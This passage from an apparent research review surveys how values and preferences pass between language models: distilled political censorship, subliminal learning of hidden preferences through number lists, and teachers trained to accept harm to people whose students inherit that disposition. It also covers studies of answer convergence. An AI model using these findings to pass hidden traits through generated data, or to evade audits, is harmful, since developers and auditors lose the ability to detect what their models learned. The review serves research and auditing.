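|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage from the documents had disappeared after 5,000 examples. But the other model's score rose over the same period, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary data seems to have moved both models towards a similar score. In work by Tice and others, values from synthetic documents survived later fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who cite that work, suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they had added their documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned.

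Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of the later data matters. They took a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 3,000 such documents and fine-tuned copies of it on 5,000 examples from either Dolly-15k or Magicoder, a coding dataset. The starting model scored 60.2% on the English questions in an expanded version of ANIMA. The Dolly model scored 35.7%. The coding model scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the starting model's score. The Dolly model also did much worse than the coding model in other languages, although both had trained only on English.

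One question came from a farmer in Australia whose land was overrun by wild horses. The Dolly model scored zero with an answer that recommended culling and fences and gave a price per head. The coding model received full marks with an answer that also suggested culling, but mentioned the difficulty of killing the horses humanely and described fertility control and rehoming.

The example suggests that brevity could explain part of the result. Dolly's guidelines didn't call for warnings or balance, and a model that imitates brief, practical answers will mention fewer ethical considerations of any kind. The Dolly model also scored 22% on control questions, compared with 56% for the starting model. These questions test whether a model limits its concern to things that could plausibly have feelings. The lower score suggests that the model became worse in general, as well as less compassionate.

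Seawell and colleagues suggest instead that helpful answers and moral judgments may rely on overlapping parts of a model, so that training one disturbs the other, while code uses largely separate parts. They did not examine the models' internals to check this. The two datasets may also differ in who wrote them, as well as in subject. The full name of the coding set, Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, suggests that its builders used Evol-Instruct, in which a model writes the answers.

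The same researchers found a 25.5-point gap between the two models on a broader English test of moral reasoning. That result looks fragile, because when they reran the test as part of a multilingual evaluation, the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points and not statistically significant.

Coding data did not keep the model's score on the English ANIMA questions from falling under GRPO. After training on 1,500 coding prompts, the score fell to 30.3%, about half its starting level. After the same number of general prompts, it fell to 15.4%. The researchers used a different reward model for each run, so the subject of the prompts may not be the only reason for the difference.

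## Do a teacher model's values pass to the models trained on its output?

A teacher model's values can reach a student model trained on its output in three ways. First, the teacher may state an opinion, such as that the city should ban cars, which the student learns to repeat. Second, the student may copy the teacher's manner, including its caveats and refusals. Third, a teacher that favours car bans may write only sums and number puzzles, and the student may still come to favour car bans. A dataset builder can look for opinions and refusals and delete them, but can't tell from reading a page of sums what else it might teach.

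### Opinions stated in the data

A few stated opinions in a teacher model's output can be enough to pass its values to a student model. DeepSeek's R1 answers many questions about Chinese politics by skipping its usual reasoning and giving the government's position, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added some of these answers to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture.

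When 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan made up about 3% of the training corpus, the student recited a stock positive answer or refused to reply to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, a censorship rate of 95.5%. With only ten of R1's answers, the rate was 82%. When the researchers replaced those ten with one repeated sentence of refusal, it rose to 98.5%. The student also began to censor other Chinese political topics that the added answers didn't cover. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those skills would not have noticed the censorship.

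The training went through this small corpus five times, and 30 records would probably matter less in a corpus of a million. But a corpus that large could easily contain thousands of answers about politics from a single teacher.

### Style, caveats and refusals

In the first wave of distillation from ChatGPT, style passed to student models more easily than ability did. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained base models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT and other public sources. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

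However, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. One example shows how the crowdworkers could have missed this. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, both ChatGPT and the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's answer was wrong throughout.

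Gudibande and colleagues didn't measure values. But caveats and refusals are also part of a model's style, and the models Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat seem to have learned them.

Abilities did pass when the data concentrated on them. After training on 6,000 generated questions of the same type as those in a factual test, the imitation models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on it. Later developers did the same on a far larger scale. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, learned mainly from correct solutions to reasoning problems. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* lists a score of 90% for one of them on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 57% for an Anthropic model released three months earlier. On a mock version of an American mathematics competition, the distilled model scored 51% and the Anthropic model 8%.

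The data explains only part of this student's performance, because the student was also far larger than the models of 2023 and started from a stronger base model. But distillation now transfers skill as well as style, so developers have more reason to use it and more chances to copy a teacher's manner unintentionally.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through unrelated text. They told the teacher in its system prompt, a hidden instruction that precedes a conversation, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed the 23% to 38% of replies that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls, and asked it for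 its favourite animal.

A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from naming the owl in about 12% of its answers to naming it in over 60%. The effect also appeared with other animals and other kinds of text, including computer code and written reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same parameters $\theta_0$, and that training moves the teacher a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $d$, the one that most increases its preference for owls. The student then takes one small training step to make its output on some text $x$ more like the teacher's. If training measures the mismatch by squared error, the student's parameters change by approximately

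$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J\, d$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $J$ describes how the output on $x$ responds to each parameter. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this change by $d$:

$$d^{\top}\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves along $d$ towards the teacher or doesn't move along $d$ at all. This holds for any text $x$, including lists of numbers. Moving along $d$ strengthened the teacher's preference for owls, so it tends to strengthen the student's too.

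The proof depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. If the student started from different ones, the mismatch would reflect every difference between the two models, and the teacher's preference for owls would be a tiny part of it. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues mostly found no effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The theorem also covers only a single training step, so, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving the same way over the many steps of real training.

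The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the best setting, a Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the rate fell to 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did produce the effect by training all parameters, but in a much smaller model.

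### What the student picks up

Most of these experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 possible answers for each teacher. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they calculated

$$\text{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

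which is the average gain in the log-probability of $z'$ over questions $q$ such as "What's your favorite color?" A student of a teacher that preferred emerald gained more for green than for emerald. Across 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases, and in 56% a closely related answer did. All the pairs shared a starting model.

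The student may also pick up a subject without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from a teacher told to love cats and others on numbers from a teacher told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher had been told to love it, and in 3% when the teacher had been told to hate it.

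An auditor who tests a student model only for its teacher's exact opinion could therefore miss a change in a related opinion. If political subjects follow the same pattern as cats, a teacher strongly opposed to car bans might produce a student that mentions car bans more often without opposing them.

### Opinions passed through exam answers

Liking owls is very different from holding a political opinion, and number lists are rare in instruction-tuning datasets. Liu and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They used pairs of their Llama 3.1 models as teachers, having trained them to side with opposite groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets: WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). None of the prompts asked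 for an opinion about politics, education or religion.

The researchers then trained students from three model families on the answers, using a separate corpus for each teacher and dataset. Their measure of transfer is the preference gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \text{Agr}(S^{+}) - \text{Agr}(S^{-})$$

where $S^+$ learned from the teacher that favoured group 1, $S^-$ learned from its opposite, and Agr is the agreement score described earlier. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points, on survey questions that the teachers' own opinion training had covered and on questions that it hadn't.

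| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | +62.8 | +29.2 |
| Student: Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| Student: Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Student: OLMo 2, 1 billion | +5.6 | +3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student family, dataset, pair of groups and method of training the teacher, but it was small. On covered questions, the students' gap was between 2% and 9% of their teachers' gap. For the political parties, which had 100 covered questions, a gap of 3.6 points amounts to three or four answers.

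Part of the gap may come from the teachers' tendency to favour certain option numbers, because WinoGrande also uses numbered options. In one pair of religion teachers, the share of WinoGrande questions answered with "1" differed by 65 percentage points. A student could copy that tendency and so appear to agree with evangelical Protestants, whose majority answers usually had the higher number. The researchers reply that gaps also appeared with MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU labels its options with letters, which all the teachers chose in similar proportions, and for GSM8K the teachers wrote out solutions. This is good evidence that the tendency doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may still inflate the average.

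### Why transfer appeared across families

Liu and colleagues' result seems to contradict the finding that subliminal learning fails when the teacher and student have different base models. Their Llama student might not be an exception, because Meta built the smaller Llama 3.2 models partly by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model that served as the teacher. But OLMo 2 comes from a different developer, and its gap was at least as large.

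A better explanation is that the effect across families is weak, so a small experiment can easily miss it. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists and compared each with control students whose teacher had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, only 14% did, and their median rise was 2.5 points.

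*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast. After training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Liu and colleagues had a good chance of detecting an effect this small because they compared students of opposite teachers and averaged over many pairs.

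The kind of text probably matters too. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues cite a conjecture that different models represent ordinary language much more similarly than they represent number lists. If so, a teacher's worked solution to a mathematics problem could carry a signal that a student model from another family can use.

The strongest evidence that a teacher's values pass to its students comes from Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*. They trained two copies of a large Qwen model on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in order to meet a goal and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered science and engineering questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that both had solved. In later tests that set an employer's goal against people's safety, the two teachers chose safety in 25% and 56% of cases, a difference of 31 percentage points. The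 difference between students trained on their answers was 28 points for a smaller, older Qwen model and 23 points for IBM's Granite.

Tang and Yen's students took on most of their teachers' difference, whereas Liu and colleagues' students took on less than a tenth. One likely reason is the length of the teachers' answers. Tang and Yen's students learned from full explanations, while Liu and colleagues' students saw only a single number or letter per question in two of the three datasets. The disposition being passed on may also matter, since willingness to risk harm could affect how a model writes about many subjects.

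Tang and Yen also looked for the signal by marking every position in an answer where the two teachers would have chosen a different next token, about 2% of positions. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap from 28 points to 20 for the Qwen student and from 23 to 10 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random positions reduced it little or not at all. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect, and sometimes added a trace of the rewriter. Dataset builders who polish a teacher's text with a second model may therefore pass on values from both models.

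Transfer between model families is still unreliable. With a Mistral model as the teacher, Tang and Yen found smaller differences, and almost none in the Granite student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that letter-counting skill passed between copies of one Qwen model but not to Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

Liu and colleagues could help settle the question by training a student from the teachers' own Llama base, keeping only correct answers and shuffling the options in the survey questions. That student's gap should be many times larger than OLMo's if shared starting weights matter most, but much closer to OLMo's if the signal lies in the meaning of the text.

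### Did R1's political refusals reach its students?

Naseh and colleagues tested the six distilled models that DeepSeek released on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored. The distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts, while DeepSeek's V3, which supplied some of their training data, censored about 13%.

Yet Perplexity, an AI search company, gives a very different figure for one of the six, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. The model card for *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, a version that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship, lists a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 for DeepSeek's model and 0.2 for Perplexity's.

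Both results could be right, because the two tests counted different things. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock statements, while Perplexity also counted evasive or overly sanitized answers. A model that discusses Tiananmen Square at length but never mentions the killings might pass the first test and fail the second. The prompts were different too. Perplexity used several languages, which can affect the result. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese but only 61% in Farsi. Perplexity also had a commercial reason to show a large improvement.

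Neither source compares the distilled model with the Llama model that DeepSeek started from, so even a real tendency to evade might not come from R1. A fair test would ask both models the same questions in Chinese and English, count refusals, and score the stance of each answer.

Refusals seem to pass to student models mainly when the training data contains refusals, which would explain the low rate of outright refusal in students trained mostly on reasoning problems. Naseh and colleagues suspect that only a few censored answers slipped into that data, and their Taiwan experiment shows what could have happened with more. Tang and Yen saw something similar. Their students' willingness to risk harm changed, but the rate at which those students refused harmful requests did not change consistently.

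A company reports a similar result less formally in cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post on the forum Hacker News. The company says it trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on a newer DeepSeek model's answers to finance tasks. The teacher's answers to politically sensitive questions were highly unusual, but the student's stayed like those of its American base model. This is one company's account of its own product, so it deserves limited weight.

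### Over several generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher's values survive a chain of ten distillation steps. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on lists of numbers generated by the owl-preferring model. At each later step, they trained another fresh copy on lists from the previous one. They ran three such chains.

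The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first student did so in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Each later student kept about 90% of the previous student's rate. If every student had kept only 56% of the previous model's rate, as the first did, the tenth would have mentioned owls in about 0.3% of answers.

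Tests of a model's answers can also miss traits passed down a chain of models. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added the tenth students' internal changes to the original model, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

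These chains were favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for having most of their output kept by the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words where it should have written numbers, little data passed the filter, and the preference disappeared. They also describe an experiment by Roe and others, covering seven traits, in which the training text openly showed the trait. The trait usually faded or held steady over repeated rounds, and in the rare runs where it grew, the model's writing got worse.

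Every model in Vo and colleagues' chains started from the same base, whereas public corpora often pass text from one family to another. If each step keeps a share $r$ of the difference between two teachers, the difference after $k$ steps is

$$g_k = g_0\, r^k$$

For Liu and colleagues' Llama student, $r$ is about 0.06 on covered questions, so two steps would reduce the teachers' gap from 62.8 points to about 0.2. For Tang and Yen's Granite student, $r$ is about 0.75, so more than half of the original difference would remain after two steps. These figures are rough estimates because Vo and colleagues' results show that later steps can lose less than the first. They also apply to students that each learn from one teacher, but a real mixture may combine answers from several teachers with different values.

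Stated opinions and refusals can pass between models with different starting weights, so they could survive a change of model family more easily. But the prompts at every step have to elicit them. If a student model has learned R1's answer about Taiwan but writes only solutions to mathematics problems for the next corpus, its output won't include that answer.

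## Are language models converging on the same answers and values, and why?

Researchers have measured how similar language models are in their answers and in their values, and the evidence of similarity is stronger for answers. Two models can give the same answer without sharing a value, as when both name the oak when asked for a tree. They can also share a value but answer very differently, as when one supports a car ban in a blunt sentence and the other in a careful page. The causes of similarity are harder to establish, because models that share a teacher often also share pretraining text, training methods and judges.

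### Answers to open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extracted 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. They chose 100 of them and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times. Software turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then compared pairs of answers by cosine similarity,

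$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. In a chart of 1,250 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible reasons for the similarity between models, but tested neither.

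Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor task with 15 newer models and 12 topics. They found more than two clusters in every topic. The original chart had reduced each answer to two dimensions, which kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. Time was also one of the least varied topics, so it was a favourable example for the hivemind claim.

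Even after the correction, the models don't look very varied. When a language model labelled what each metaphor compared time to, a river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers. In the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The river was so dominant that there was no second large cluster.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the 0.8 threshold. Two metaphors that compare the same subject to a river and to a thief express different ideas, but they share a subject, a length and a format. Depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, 20% or 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers were therefore still more similar than this baseline, but by much less than the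 comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

Neither team had a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from people, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### One word at a time

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Counting exact matches avoided the problem of scoring similarity. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Oak" and "hammer" each made up 95% of the answers in their categories. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time and the next most common word, "apple", about 5% of the time.

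Even models that avoided the favourite answer tended to agree on an alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Oak also came first in 95% of replies when Parikh removed the one-word limit, so the limit didn't cause the pattern.

Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples from 20 of the categories about two decades earlier. The most common answer in each category made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 31% of the students named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States but models did so in only two of 820 answers. The two groups followed different procedures, so the size of the gap is approximate. But students from one country probably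 give less varied answers than people in general, so the comparison probably understates the gap between models and people in general.

Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were, given the answers of all the others:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. If 790 of 832 answers are "oak" and there are ten distinct answers, an answer of "oak" scores 0.09 bits and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, so Phi-4's answers were typically about 20 times less likely among the other models than Opus 4.5's were.

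These figures measure how similar models are, not whether they are becoming more similar. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors, while several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no clear trend across the six main developers after separating small models from large ones.

The same narrowing affects advice about public policy. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for the best solution to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each. They compared base models with post-trained versions in eight open model families. Post-training reduced the variety of solutions. Across families, it made renewable energy more common, and social and political change and alternative economic systems rarer.

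The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for the smaller base models. If a base model mentioned it in 10% of its answers, a model with 45 times the odds would do so in 83%. On poverty and homelessness, post-training made models mention universal basic income more often and reform of landlords' practices less often. A model can leave out a policy without opposing it, but a user who asks for options won't learn about that policy from the answer.

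### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

Shared values among models from different countries would be stronger evidence of convergence than similarity among American models alone. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The second has 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. They compared the models' average ratings with those of about 1,000 Chinese and American people on the first questionnaire and about 5,000 on the second.

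All the models compared answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to the Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to the Chinese participants, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the gap slightly. Much of the difference came from a few subjects. The models and the Americans considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

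The first questionnaire doesn't separate the two nations well. Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, perhaps because the Chinese participants' answers varied more. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model leaned towards the Americans considerably more than the Chinese average did. For the second questionnaire, the main comparison excludes five models that always refused some questions, such as the one about abortion.

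Two other studies put Chinese models closer to Chinese norms. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 how much they resembled the people in 40 short descriptions. R1 gave lower ratings to descriptions of people who wanted power or success, which Segerer connects with collectivist culture. But R1 wrote that, as an AI, it had no ambitions. Gemini also wrote that it had no personal desire to impress others, yet rated itself "a little like" a person who did. The difference may reflect how the two companies trained their chatbots to talk about themselves. Segerer also predicted that R1 would rate kindness and equality higher than the other models did, but it didn't.

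In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, including "Unpaid internships should be banned". Two American models, GPT 4.1 and Llama 3, answered in English, and two Chinese models, R1 and Qwen 2.5, answered in Chinese. The researchers converted the answers into scores from −2 to +2 on six cultural scales devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as acceptance of unequal power. They found that each pair of models followed its own country's pattern on all six scales.

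For that comparison, however, they kept only the statements on which the two pairs had responded differently. Statements with the same response add nothing to the difference between the pairs, so leaving them out makes the average gap larger. If the pairs differ on $k$ of $N$ statements, then

$$D_{\text{kept}} = \frac{N}{k}\,D_{\text{all}}$$

where $D_{\text{all}}$ is the average gap over all the statements and $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the gap over those that remain. If the pairs differ on one statement in ten, the published gap is ten times the real one.

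Across all the statements, however, Llama scored −0.52 and DeepSeek −0.43 on acceptance of unequal power, while GPT scored −0.10 and Qwen −0.04. Llama's closest match was DeepSeek on five of the six scales. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek often departed from the Chinese pattern, though they think Qwen followed it closely. With only two models from each country, a difference between Qwen and Llama could easily come from their individual developers rather than their countries.

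One report also suggests that a model's country of origin predicts little about its values. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz writes that *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models and found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were close together, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model were far apart. Tunguz adds that most of the models leaned towards individualism and self-expression. This second-hand summary deserves less weight than the studies with published methods.

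### Forcing a choice

On a rating scale, a model can stay near the middle or deny having opinions. A forced choice makes both harder. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes two possible states of the world and tells the model to reply only with the letter of the one it prefers. The researchers also swap the order of the options, since a model may favour the first one, and combine the results into a probability.

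The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), gives models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek thousands of paired choices, then ranks people, companies and countries by how much each model favours them. According to Parikh's summary, the models' rankings are almost identical. This fits the almost perfect correlation between American and Chinese models' choices in the Reddit dilemmas described earlier.

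However, a ranking can hide large differences between models. A model that prefers one country to another 55% of the time produces the same order as one that does so 95% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies choices among real tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes, and finds that models diverge in open-ended work as agents. It also cites research by Buchanan and Foster in which all the models avoided risk in economic settings, but to very different degrees.

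| Work | What the models did | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | Rated 55 survey items | Chinese and American models both closer to Americans | One questionnaire separates the two nations poorly |
| Segerer | Compared themselves with 40 described people | DeepSeek lower on power and success | May measure how a chatbot describes itself |
| Negru and colleagues | Agreed or disagreed with debate statements | Each pair followed its own country's pattern | Main comparison keeps only the differences |
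| Phan and colleagues | Chose between two people, companies or countries | Nearly identical rankings | Rankings omit the strength of a preference |
| *AI Revealed Preferences* | Worked as agents on open-ended tasks | Models diverged | Behaviour also depends on ability |

The results are compatible if models share a broad outlook but differ in how strongly they hold it and how they act on it. A survey average or a ranking mostly captures the shared outlook. Haslett and colleagues offer the best evidence on nationality, because they tested ten models from each country and compared them directly with thousands of people. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them.

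### When does the similarity appear?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models at successive stages of training. After SFT, a model's answers to the same request already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most requests. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning raised this similarity only a little. These figures compare each model's answers with its own other answers, and don't necessarily show how similar they are to other models' answers.

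Parikh's stage-by-stage scores do compare each model with the others. A lower score means more conventional answers.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT made the largest difference in all three. Part of the improvement comes from learning to answer at all, because a base model may continue a prompt without answering it, which raises its score. Parikh therefore also measured the probability each base model gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already gave the other models' favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share.

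Fortier and colleagues tested the role of the fine-tuning data directly. They added 30 metaphors to most of the LIMA corpus to teach a Llama 3.1 base model the format "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. The trained model still favoured one comparison for four of these five topics, including the river for time.

They then trained new copies with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor was already the model's most common comparison, it appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The models didn't pick up deliberately odd comparisons with food at all, and one trained on "Time is a sandwich" still wrote about rivers.

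Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can reveal and strengthen a shared preference but can't introduce one. Their next experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in a corpus of about a thousand examples. Naseh and colleagues found that ten of R1's answers about Taiwan, in a corpus of similar size, were enough to make a model censor most questions on the subject. A teacher model that writes hundreds of thousands of answers can easily repeat the same idea more often than that. Fortier and colleagues note that they used one base model, a small corpus and five topics, and did not test a change in the data as a whole.

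### The rival causes

**Pretraining text.** Developers train on much of the same web text, so their base models may tend towards the same answers before any fine-tuning. To test this, Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the opening "Sure! Happy to help", followed by the start of a metaphor. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The models agreed on some topics before SFT, but not on time, the best-known example.

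Word frequency alone can't explain the models' favourite answers. Parikh found that the favourite was a more common word than the models' other answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models almost never gave it when asked for a vegetable. If they had chosen in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have taken about 12% of answers on average, but it took 63%. A model could still have learned from pretraining that "carrot" is the usual reply to this question.

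Pretraining and distillation also overlap, because base models are trained on web text that includes chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why Qwen 3 needed less prompting than the other models to produce uniform answers. If so, some of the apparent influence of human writing comes from older models.

**Training objectives.** In a review, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that next-word prediction itself favours likely continuations and smooths over unusual ones. But a model lowers its loss most by matching the proportions in its training text, so a perfectly trained one could be as varied as its sources. The narrowing can come later, when software picks the next token. A setting called temperature, $T$, changes the original probabilities $p_i$ to

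$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives "river" a probability of 60%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%, sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0 the model always chooses "river". Preference optimization can have a similar effect by turning a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Lower temperatures and preference optimization make models more alike only if the models already favour the same answers, so they can strengthen a shared tendency but don't explain where it came from.

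Developers often use the same few models to judge answers, such as GPT-4 for UltraFeedback and GPT-4o for Tülu 3. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments of each item and found that automated judges matched people less well on items where people disagreed. A judge that rates one of several equally good answers as the best could push unrelated models in the same direction. But much of the similarity is already present after SFT, and judges could explain that part only if they had also filtered the SFT data, as many developers now have them do.

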